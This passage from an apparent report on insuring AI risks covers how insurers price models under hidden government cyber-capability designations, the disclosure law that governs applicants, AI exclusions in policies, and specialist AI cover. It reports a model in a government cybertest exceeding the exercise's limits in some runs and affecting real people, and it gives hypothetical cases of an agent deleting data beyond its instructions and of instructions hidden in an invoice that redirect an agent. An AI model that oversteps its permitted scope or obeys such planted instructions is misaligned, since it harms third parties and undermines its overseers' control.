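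Random checks would also help when the model changes during the policy year, which can happen quickly. In AISI's tests, a version of Mythos Preview that appeared only a month after the model's launch was the first to complete the "Cooling Tower" simulation. Suppose the freight company's supplier replaces its model after six months and the new one makes twice as many errors on customs forms. The expected loss for the year rises from $200,000 to $300,000. Quarterly tests would reveal the change within three months. The insurer could also name the model version in the policy and require notice of any replacement.

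### Losses that no test samples

None of this works for the largest losses. Suppose a developer's model performs a billion tasks a year and there is a 1 percent yearly chance that one of them causes a catastrophe, or one catastrophe per 100 billion tasks. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, a tester would need to see about 300 billion tasks without a catastrophe, which is 300 years of normal use.

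Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it treats tasks as random draws, while a criminal who wants to cause a catastrophe will keep looking for a request that works. Red teamers imitate this search, and Trout and colleagues argue that the results can show an insurer the upper limit of a loss. This is plausible for a deployer's agent with fixed permissions, since an agent with no access to the company's bank account cannot empty it. A frontier developer has less control over what its customers connect to the model, so its insurer should prepare for outcomes at least as bad as the worst that red teamers find.

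Tests sometimes reveal a danger that they were not designed to measure. In 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skill by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An underwriter should add such events to its loss scenarios, but cannot use 9 in 43 as their probability for a product with safeguards.

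Claims history will not fill the gap either, although it does for the freight company. The developer's insurer would probably see no catastrophic claim in ten years whether the yearly chance was 1 percent or 3 percent, as with the shared failure in the invented book of 1,000 policies.

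## How a hidden government designation changes the price

The government's classified test might help to sort riskier models from safer ones where other tests and claims history fall short, but insurers cannot see the results. The effect on the price depends on who can see them. A developer may know that the government has designated its model when its insurer does not. Usually neither a deployer nor its insurer knows. Sometimes the insurer can make a fair guess, because the developer delays a release or restricts it to a few customers.

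### When only the developer knows

George Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can shrink when one side knows more than the other. Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the cars left on the market are worse than average. In insurance, the seller lacks the information and the safe customers leave.

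Suppose several developers each want $500 million of cover, and one in five has a designated model. A developer with a designated model has a 4 percent yearly chance of a loss that uses up all its cover, and a developer without one has a 1 percent chance, so their expected yearly losses are $20 million and $5 million. Each will pay up to 1.4 times its expected loss, which is $28 million for a designated developer and $7 million for an undesignated one. The example leaves out expenses and the risk load.

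An insurer that could see the designations would charge designated developers $20 million and undesignated ones $5 million, and everyone would buy. An insurer that cannot see them has to charge everyone the average, which is $8 million. The undesignated developers will pay at most $7 million, so they leave. The remaining customers cost the insurer $20 million each, so it raises the price to that amount. Four developers in five go without cover, although they would have paid more than their cover cost to provide.

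The undesignated developers stay only if the average price is $7 million or less. If *s* is the designated share, the condition is:

*5 + 15s ≤ 7*

The pool is therefore sustainable only if the designated share is below about 13 percent. If the insurer adds 10 percent for expenses, the limit falls to about 9 percent.

Competition can break up even a pool that meets this condition, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. If 10 percent of developers are designated, the pooled price is $6.5 million. Suppose a rival offers $450 million of cover for $5.7 million, and developers value every dollar of cover equally. An undesignated developer will switch, because it saves $0.8 million and gives up cover worth $0.7 million to it. A designated developer will stay, because the cover it would give up is worth $2.8 million to it. The first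 insurer is left with the riskier customers, who pay about a third of what it costs to insure them.

Insurers can use the same difference to sort their customers. For example, they could offer a choice of $500 million of cover for $20 million or $170 million for $1.7 million. A designated developer would gain slightly more from the large policy and an undesignated developer would prefer the small one, so insurers could infer each developer's status from its choice. But undesignated developers, though safer, would get only about a third of the cover they want. The scheme also fails if a designated developer can buy small policies from three insurers, which would give it $510 million of cover for $5.1 million.

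The example probably overstates the problem for the largest companies, because an insurer can usually guess the status of their newest closed models. Publishing the designation would also leave much of the information gap in place, because a developer knows far more than its insurer about its own safeguards, near misses and plans.

### Why safer developers may be unable to prove it

A safe developer would like to show the insurer its result. In theory, this could solve the problem without a disclosure rule. Suppose four developers have government scores that imply expected losses of $5 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million. If none reveals its score, the insurer charges each the average of $12.5 million. The safest developer therefore shows its score and pays $5 million. The average for the other three is now $15 million, so the second developer shows its score too. The third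 then faces a price of $17.5 million and does the same. Only the riskiest developer has not shown its score, so the insurer can infer it and charge $20 million.

Economists call this process unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument that year. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), their result holds when disclosure costs nothing and the insurer knows that the applicant has the information. The insurer must also be able to check what the applicant tells it. All three conditions may fail when the designation is hidden.

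**Disclosure may be illegal.** US banks have been in this position for decades. Bank examiners give each bank a secret grade from 1 (best) to 5, called a CAMELS rating after the things it measures, such as capital, management and earnings. Early in 2005, federal banking regulators learned that some insurers were asking for or requiring the rating before selling banks directors and officers cover. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS's *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005) warned banks that telling an insurer without permission could be a crime. Banks also could not "make any representations" about the findings, so even a bank with the top rating could not lawfully use it to seek better terms. The regulators also asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to help stop insurers from asking. regreport.info's *OCC* (2019) shows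 that one of the regulators repeated the warning 14 years later.

Insurers could still cover banks because they had other evidence. The regulators referred them to quarterly financial reports, private credit ratings and public enforcement orders. After a wave of mismanagement claims in the 1980s, underwriters sold this cover almost exclusively to "very solvent, well-run" institutions, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Regulatory Exclusions* (2016). An underwriter can judge solvency fairly well from public accounts. Frontier developers file no comparable standard report on what their models can do, and each chooses most of the tests in its own system cards.

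**The insurer may be unable to check a developer's claim.** If developers may disclose whether their models are designated but the government won't confirm it, any developer can say that its model is below the threshold. The insurer then has little reason to rely on the statement, although a developer that makes a false one could lose its cover later.

**The developer may not have a result.** Submitting a model is voluntary, so an insurance applicant that doesn't mention a designation may be hiding one or may never have submitted its model. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed this kind of uncertainty in companies where shareholders do not know whether managers have private information. Managers with bad news can stay silent because shareholders cannot distinguish them from managers with no news.

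Suppose 50 of 100 developers have had their models tested. In each half, 10 models are over the threshold and 40 are under it. The 40 tested developers with models under the threshold show their results and pay $5 million each. The other 60 show no results, and 20 of them have a model over the threshold, so the insurer charges each of the 60 $10 million. An untested developer expects to lose $8 million on average and would pay up to $11.2 million, so it buys the cover. A developer that knows its model is designated pays $10 million for cover that costs the insurer $20 million.

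The insurer could instead assume the worst and charge every silent developer $20 million. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this assumption can lead everyone who has information to disclose it, even when some have none. In the example, designated developers would gain nothing by hiding their designation. But the 50 untested developers would go uninsured, because $20 million is far more than they will pay. They would have a good reason to get tested, provided the government let them show the result.

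### When neither side knows

If a deployer does not know whether its supplier's model is designated, it cannot exploit the insurer's ignorance, so the secrecy does not cause adverse selection. The insurer may still add an ambiguity load, which is an extra charge for not knowing the probability of a loss. Most of the evidence on the size of these loads comes from surveys in which researchers asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks.

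*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three of these surveys. In the first, 463 of the 1,165 actuaries who received a questionnaire gave valid answers. One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a part that would cost $100 to repair. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the expected cost was $1 per computer. Some actuaries read that the probability was well established, and others read that it was ambiguous. The researchers also varied whether the parts failed independently or all together.

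| Median premium per computer, expected cost $1 | Known probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All parts fail together | $1.22 | about $11 |

Ambiguity multiplied the premium by nine when all the parts failed together, but only doubled it at a 10 percent chance of failure. Roughly speaking, AI insurers worry about a shared failure with a small and disputed probability. But only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the ninefold increase is a rough figure. Six other actuaries refused to insure the risk, and all six had received an ambiguous version.

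The second survey collected 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 companies. For a leaking underground tank with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, the average answer implied a premium of about $17,500 when the probability and the loss were both clear. That premium rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and to $32,300 when the size of the loss was also uncertain. Reinsurers showed the same pattern in the third survey, although only 9 percent of them replied.

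Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, found a smaller effect. They asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States to price flood, hurricane and fire cover for homes. In the clear case, two modelling firms both put the yearly chance of a $100,000 claim at 1 percent. In one ambiguous case, both firms gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In another, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent. Average one-year premiums were 25 to 30 percent higher in the ambiguous cases.

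Simple averaging could explain most of that increase. The midpoint of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity might charge 25 percent more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a significant difference, but their accepted manuscript subtracts an expected loss of $1,125 where the midpoint gives $1,250. The medians are more persuasive because they rose by 50 to 92.5 percent. None of the surveys involved real contracts, and an underwriter who could lose a customer to a cheaper rival might add less.

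Part of an ambiguity load is ordinary prudence, since a large pool does not protect an insurer that has the probability of a claim wrong. Suppose an insurer sells 500 policies of $1 million each to users of one model. Depending on what the model can do, the probability of a claim is either 1 percent for every policy or 2 percent for every policy, and the insurer thinks the two are equally likely. Its best estimate of total claims is $7.5 million, but the true expected total is either $5 million or $10 million, and it needs capital for the worse possibility.

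The designation matters little to many deployers. A model's ability to break into computers has little bearing on how often it enters the wrong tariff code, so an insurer has no good reason to charge a freight company extra for not knowing the designation. It matters more if a government decision could make the model unavailable. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June lasted 19 days and that customers had no warning. A company that lost $50,000 a day would have lost $950,000, and every other customer without a substitute would have been losing money at the same time.

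Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers and found that their willingness to sell cover depended on the kind of ambiguity. Reinsurers would probably still sell cover, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse at any price if they thought "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". Kunreuther and colleagues link these refusals to adverse selection. A designation that the deployer does not know resembles an unfamiliar risk. A developer that knows its designation but cannot share it is much closer to the case in which reinsurers refuse. A primary insurer that cannot buy reinsurance may have to refuse too.

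### What a delayed release reveals

Insurers can see some effects of government review. A developer may announce a model and then release it only to selected partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. To estimate how much such signals help insurers, consider again the developers who want $500 million of cover, with a designated share of 20 percent. Assume that 70 percent of designated models are visibly delayed or released only to a restricted group, and that 20 percent of other models are too, for ordinary reasons such as bugs or a shortage of computing power.

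Out of 100 developers, 30 release late, and 14 of those have a designated model. A late developer therefore has about a 47 percent chance of having a designated model, compared with 20 percent across all developers, and the average price for late developers is about $12 million. Only 6 of the 70 developers who release on time have a designated model, so their price is about $6.3 million. That is below the $7 million limit, so the 64 undesignated developers in this group can buy cover again. The 16 undesignated developers who release late cannot, because they are charged the same price as the late developers with designated models.

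This works only if reviews cause delays that outsiders can see. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A developer that has not announced a release date can wait for months without anyone noticing. If only 40 percent of designated models are visibly late, 12 designated developers are among the 76 that seem on time. The price for that group rises to about $7.4 million, and the undesignated developers leave.

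A delay can also have a cause unrelated to the threshold. VandeHei reports that the administration asked companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption. The length of a delay is hard to interpret too, because, as De Mooy points out, the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when the 30-day period starts or what justifies an extension.

A quick release doesn't prove that a model is weak, because the framework reportedly exempts open models. Insurers may also be unable to substitute foreign test results, such as the UK's, for the secret American ones, because the framework might prevent developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner lists this as an open question.

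### What an applicant has to disclose

An insurer could also rely on the law, which punishes applicants who hide important facts. An English court heard a case involving a state secret as early as 1766. George Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post in Sumatra, had insured against its capture by a European enemy. When the French took it, the underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter had not disclosed how weak the fort was. According to the law report reproduced in *The History of Insurance*, Boehm's lawyers argued that he would never have charged as little as 4 percent if he had seen the governor's letters.

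The judge, Lord Mansfield, sided with Carter. Tilley, in *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*, quotes his reasoning that Boehm knew the governor "could not disclose it, consistent with his duty". Boehm had sold the policy without asking a question, so he had accepted the risk of the fort's condition. An insurer that knows a developer may hold a secret finding, and sells cover without asking about it, could face the same argument. The parallel is imperfect because Mansfield also noted that Boehm could have learned about the fort from other people, while an underwriter has no such way to learn about a classified designation.

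The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys cover. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, give enough information to put a prudent insurer on notice to ask more, as Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) explains. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about the cover or its terms. A designation that quadrupled the chance of a loss would clearly be material.

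If the developer breaks this duty, but not deliberately or recklessly, and the insurer would merely have charged more, the insurer can cut the claim in proportion. A developer that paid $5 million for cover the insurer would have priced at $20 million would receive a quarter of a $500 million loss, or $125 million. But under the Act, a company's knowledge is mainly what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, plus what a reasonable search would reveal. If only a few engineers with security clearance know the finding, the company may not count as knowing it.

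In the United States, disclosure rules vary by state. Outside marine insurance, an applicant usually has to answer questions truthfully but does not have to volunteer everything. An insurer can generally cancel a policy if the application misstated a material fact. California, where several leading developers are headquartered, is stricter. Its insurance code requires each side to communicate material facts that the other cannot find out, and lets an insurer cancel even if the concealment was unintentional.

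Whether a developer must, may or cannot disclose its designation depends on the legal status of the finding:

- If the finding is classified, the developer cannot tell an underwriter who lacks clearance, and no term in an insurance contract can change that.
- If the finding is unclassified but a nondisclosure agreement with the government covers it, the developer would need the government's permission.
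- If neither restriction applies, the developer may disclose it. Under English or Californian rules it probably must.

No public source shows which of these applies to the government's findings. No known ruling addresses whether a duty of secrecy to the US government excuses an applicant from its duty to an insurer. Under the UK Act, an applicant need not disclose facts that the insurer already knows, ought to know or has chosen not to ask about, but there is no exception for facts that the law forbids the applicant to reveal.

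A developer might comply with both duties by telling the insurer that it holds government assessments it is not allowed to discuss. That could be enough to put a prudent insurer on notice, and *Carter v Boehm* suggests that an insurer who then sells the policy would bear the risk. But if only designated developers give this warning, it may reveal the designation. If every developer with a tested model used the same wording, the warning would reveal nothing about the test result and would not help the insurer set a price.

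To cancel the policy or reduce the claim after a loss, the insurer would have to prove what the developer knew, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. Harsher penalties for silence might not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller who faces higher damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value may disclose it less often. Something similar could happen in insurance if insurers who expected to recover their money from dishonest applicants became less suspicious of silent ones.

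### How much the secrecy matters

A hidden designation arguably has little effect on the price, because the order's test measures only cyber capability, while much of the litigation against developers concerns copyright and other matters. Suppose that a fifth of an undesignated developer's $5 million expected loss comes from cyber incidents, and that a designation quadruples only that part. The designated developer's expected loss is then $8 million, not $20 million. If 20 percent of developers are designated, the pooled price is $5.6 million and everyone buys. Under these assumptions, everyone would keep buying until about two-thirds of developers had a designated model.

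The risk load can also reduce the designation's effect on the price. The developer in the opening case had a 1 percent chance of a $100 million claim, which gave an expected loss of $1 million and a risk load of $9.9 million if the insurer had no other policies. A 4 percent chance would raise the expected loss to $4 million, but the risk load would barely change, at $9.6 million, because the insurer already holds capital for almost the whole $100 million. The total would rise from $10.9 million to $13.6 million, or 25 percent, for four times the risk. If the insurer did not know the designation and charged an average price, an undesignated developer would pay about $11.4 million. That is 5 percent too much, but a developer willing to pay $10.9 million would probably accept it.

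This argument fails if the designation moves the probability across the 1-in-200 threshold, where the price jumps as it did for the invented book of 1,000 policies. At 0.4 percent the price is $0.4 million, and at 1.6 percent it is again about $11.4 million. An insurer unsure which side of the threshold a developer falls on risks a far larger pricing error than one choosing between 1 and 4 percent.

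A restricted release may make a designated model safer than an undesignated one. If only a hundred or so approved organisations can use the model, criminals have fewer ways to reach it. Suppose this cuts the designated developer's chance of a $500 million loss to 0.5 percent, while the others stay at 1 percent. The pooled price is then $4.5 million, but designated developers would pay at most $3.5 million, so adverse selection drives them out instead of the undesignated developers.

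It is uncertain how long such protection lasts. The Gallagher Re report summarised by Risk & Insurance places Chinese developers about six months behind American ones, and a policy usually runs for twelve months. Restricting customers also does not prevent accidents before release. The OpenAI test in July led to the break-in at Hugging Face while the model was still in development.

A published threshold could be useful to insurers even though it would not be a loss probability. They could quote developers above and below it separately, so safer developers would no longer have to subsidise riskier ones, although the gap between the two prices would be largely a guess. CAMELS ratings are not loss probabilities either, but some insurers required them until the regulators objected.

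## How insurers exclude AI losses

An insurer can exclude AI losses from a policy instead of guessing what an undisclosed finding means. It then doesn't have to estimate how likely those losses are, so it doesn't need the government's threshold. Adding a page to the policy also costs almost nothing, while testing a small business's AI could cost more than the business pays for all its cover.

Joe Lam of Verisk helped write the standard US exclusions for generative AI. Verisk's subsidiary, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), drafts policy forms for much of the industry. Lam argues in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". With an exclusion, for example, an insurer that doesn't want to cover a restaurant's chatbot can still cover the restaurant when customers slip on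 a wet floor.

### How silent cover arises

A general liability policy pays when a business accidentally injures someone or damages their property, unless the policy excludes the cause. If a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and the customer ends up in hospital, a policy that never mentions AI will probably pay. The insurer may have based the premium on the restaurant's sales and charged nothing for the chatbot.

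This seems to be normal. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* lists cyber, directors and officers (D&O), and technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies as the other main sources of silent cover for AI agents.

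Insurers have dealt with silent cover before. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, for example, led to claims under property policies. That year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK insurers, told them to identify and manage such hidden exposure. Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, went further in bulletins in 2019 and 2020, which required insurers to cover or exclude cyber losses expressly, with a 2020 deadline for property business (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

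Lloyd's required insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, though it did not require them to offer that cover. US regulators have not set a similar requirement for AI. The ISO exclusions are optional, and a policy without one leaves it unclear whether AI losses are covered. Leung and colleagues want state regulators to adopt the Lloyd's requirement for AI, because the regulators' existing AI bulletin deals only with insurers' own use of the technology.

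### What the exclusions remove

ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the wording of three:

- **CG 40 47** is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some copyright claims.
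- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work, such as a contractor's liability after a job is finished.

All three apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The word "responses" could make this definition very broad. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that passes a run of defective products. Few engineers would call that generative AI, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response. The definition also doesn't distinguish systems by capability, so a covered frontier model and a tool that drafts invitations fall under the same exclusion.

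W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It removes coverage for claims connected with any "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI by "any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It defines AI to include systems that make predictions or decisions as well as those that generate content. An insurer could refuse a claim even if the plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved, or if someone other than the policyholder used it. For example, the exclusion might apply if a company lost money to a criminal's deepfake and its shareholders then sued its directors.

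Other insurers have written their own versions. The law blog Policyholder Pulse quotes one from Hamilton Insurance Group that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI and names ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurers, explains that excluding claims "for" something is much narrower than excluding claims "arising out of" it. Suppose a retailer's AI sets prices too low for a month, profits collapse and shareholders sue. Their claim is for investment losses, so a policy that excluded only claims "for" AI errors would probably still cover it, while one that excluded claims "arising out of" AI probably would not.

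CG 40 47 could also exclude a claim when AI did little of the work. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could remove cover for the whole claim.

It is uncertain how broadly courts will read AI exclusions. California courts read "arising from" broadly even in exclusions, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Policyholder Pulse reports that a California appeals court denied the company Practice Fusion more than $118 million of D&O cover because of a broad exclusion for professional services.

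Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, takes the policyholders' side. He says that courts consistently read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the Californian cases. He also argues that insurers would not need the new exclusions unless their older policies covered AI. Insurers can reply, as the analysis in PropertyCasualty360 does, that the forms only clarify what they always intended. But according to the same analysis, adding one of the forms will generally reduce cover.

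### How many insurers have adopted them

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state filings up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that the search found 4,078 AI exclusion records, up from none in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record belongs to one state, so an insurer that files one form nationwide can account for about fifty, and the totals don't measure how many insurers or policies exclude AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway.

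State regulators rarely refuse insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, though published approval rates differ. CSIS cites a report in The Information that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, gives a rate of only about 41 percent, based on the data firm Insuraviews' study of filings from January to 21 April. Insuraviews also found that regulators had refused less than 1 percent, so most of the rest were probably still waiting for a decision. When regulators do refuse, they object mostly to overly broad wording or a missing definition of AI.

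Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the filings that Insuraviews studied. About 40 percent of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has reached its limit, so insurers were protecting themselves first against the largest claims.

Nobody has published a figure for the share of US businesses whose policies now exclude AI. State filings don't show it, because insurers don't have to use the forms they file, and the filings largely omit the more lightly regulated surplus lines insurers, which had some of the earliest AI exclusions. AIG told reporters it had no current plans to use its own exclusion, and Lam did not know in July how many insurers had adopted ISO's. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies, but gives no number.

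### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues asked which AI losses insurers publicly say they will cover. They listed 55 threats, from invented facts to malicious instructions hidden in emails, and compared each with 26 insurance products: 14 that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, using product pages, filings and press reports available in May 2026.

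Insurers had no visible position on 969 combinations. Of the other 461, the coders marked 52.7 percent as covered, 27.5 percent as silent and 19.7 percent as excluded. The study sorts the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expressly covered | Invented facts, copyright infringement, declining accuracy | Several insurers offer cover for each |
| 2. Silent | Staff using AI without permission, attacks that run up a company's AI bill | Older policies may or may not pay |
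| 3. Excluded | Losses under the Berkley form or similar exclusions for architects and engineers | Some insurers refuse risks that others accept |
| 4. Outside ordinary insurance | Agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication; false claims about a company's AI; failure of a widely used model | The remedy is safer design, the act is deliberate, or losses arrive together |

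Of these examples, Leung and colleagues consider only the failure of a widely used model to be a new problem for insurance. They found no public product that would protect insurers against such a failure across all their customers.

The 52.7 percent figure is a poor measure of how much AI risk businesses have insured. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the policy, so Leung and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. It also gives a small specialist product the same weight as a type of policy that millions of firms hold.

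The covered share also depends on how the coders read the ISO forms. They counted only the threats that the public wording directly names, so they marked the forms as excluding only three, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion. If they had read the ISO forms as broadly as Berkley's exclusion, and the extra 36 combinations had not already been coded, the covered share would have fallen to about 49 percent.

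A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, shows much less coverage than the Leung study. It sets 14 AI risks against eight main types of business insurance and marks coverage as available for only 13 of the 112 combinations. The two results are compatible because the table leaves out most of the specialist AI products in the Leung study. The table better reflects the coverage available to a business that buys only ordinary policies.

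The cover insurers offer also does not match the losses that occur. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered declining model accuracy, which had caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident.

### An agent deletes a client's data

To see how these policies fit together, suppose a bookkeeping firm builds an AI agent on another company's model. The firm tells the agent to remove duplicates from a client's sales records, but the agent also deletes the originals. The client spends $300,000 rebuilding the records, loses $700,000 in sales and demands $1 million from the firm.

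| Policy | Would it pay? | Where the dispute would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's E&O | Probably, unless it excludes AI | Whether the firm "created" the software that failed |
| Firm's general liability | Probably not, even without CG 40 47 | Whether lost data is damaged property |
| Firm's cyber | Doubtful | Whether anyone gained unauthorised access |
| Client's own cyber or property | Possibly | Whether a supplier's mistake is a covered event |
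| Firm's specialist AI policy | Probably, if it covers agent errors | Whether the firm was eligible to buy it |

The firm would naturally claim under its E&O policy, which covers financial losses from poor professional work. With a $50,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $950,000. But some E&O policies cover only software "developed or created by the insured", according to the website State of AI, which cites a Harvard Law School forum. The firm built the agent but not the model, so the insurer might refuse to pay if the model caused the mistake.

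If the policy had Berkley's exclusion, it would no longer matter who built what. The client's lawyers might then add an allegation unrelated to AI, that the firm negligently failed to keep backups. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that an insurer may still have to defend a policyholder against a claim that mixes AI and non-AI allegations. The insurer would answer that the missing backups mattered only because an AI agent had deleted the originals. A court that reads "arising out of" broadly could well agree.

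CG 40 47 makes little difference here because standard general liability policies cover damage to tangible property and do not treat electronic data as tangible. The form would matter if the agent had instead given a warehouse robot an instruction that injured someone.

The cyber policy might pay if a criminal had hidden an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to delete the records. Leung and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether tricking an AI this way counts as unauthorised access. The argument for coverage is much weaker if the agent made a mistake while using permissions the firm had given it.

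The firm could also try to recover money from the model's developer. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and says that other developers offer comparable terms. If the firm had paid $40,000 in that period, it could recover at most that amount. Without E&O cover, it would owe the other $960,000 itself. If it had only $200,000 and went bankrupt, the client would be left with a loss of at least $760,000.

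Whether the government had designated the underlying model would not affect the answer under any of these policies.

### What exclusions protect and what they cost

Excluding a loss can be good for policyholders as well as insurers. In the hypothetical book of 1,000 policies, the insurer charged $572 million in premiums because a 0.8 percent chance of a shared AI failure forced it to hold about $5.9 billion of capital. If every policy excluded that failure, the expected loss would be $52 million, the 1-in-200 loss about $120 million and the total premium about $57 million. Many policyholders would give up cover worth $48 million a year on average to save about $515 million.

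But CG 40 47 also excludes many losses that are not shared, such as the restaurant chatbot's bad answer, which affects one customer and which an insurer could learn to price. An exclusion only for failures at a model's developer would protect the insurer's capital while removing much less of its customers' coverage. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try such exclusions. The Insuraviews presenters expect some to make exceptions for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit.

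Broad exclusions might also make insurers less interested in how AI fails. An insurer that pays no AI claims collects no data on them and has no reason to ask for better safeguards. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Silent cover is not much better, since most insurers were not studying the risk when they unknowingly covered it. The greater loss of information may come from policyholders. A company that is covered only if AI played no part in an accident has a reason not to keep records of how it used AI, and an insurer would later need those records to set a price.

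The exclusions create demand for new products. CSIS reports that in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by Jia and colleagues, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Buyers may not pay what they say they would, and a 10 percent increase may not be enough. Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, but Trades Coverage found no comparable AI policy from state-licensed insurers.

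Competition may limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expects most types of policy to get some kind of AI exclusion, but thinks some insurers will hold back to avoid losing customers or will charge extra for AI instead. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A customer with a good broker may also be able to negotiate an exclusion away, as the law firm Haynes Boone (2026) advises, though a small business has less bargaining power.

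### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative cover, which a policy grants in express terms, comes mostly from specialist firms that sell policies on behalf of larger insurers. These are the main products with published limits:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million | Audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
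| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | $25 million | Repeated assessments of the model's quality |
| Munich Re with Mosaic | A model that misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | Review of how the developer built and monitors the model |

Testudo started selling insurance in January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says that Testudo's policy covers injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and financial losses caused by generative AI, without an invasive audit. That would replace much of the coverage that CG 40 47 removes. But Testudo does not insure AI developers, or vendors that adapt a model into their own product. The bookkeeping firm might therefore be turned away because it built its agent, though it might have qualified if it had bought a finished one.

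Established insurers are also adding AI cover to existing policies. CSIS reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. The cyber insurer Coalition pays the cost of responding to a deepfake. However, Leung and colleagues note that any money a company sends to the fraudster may be covered only by its crime policy, if at all.

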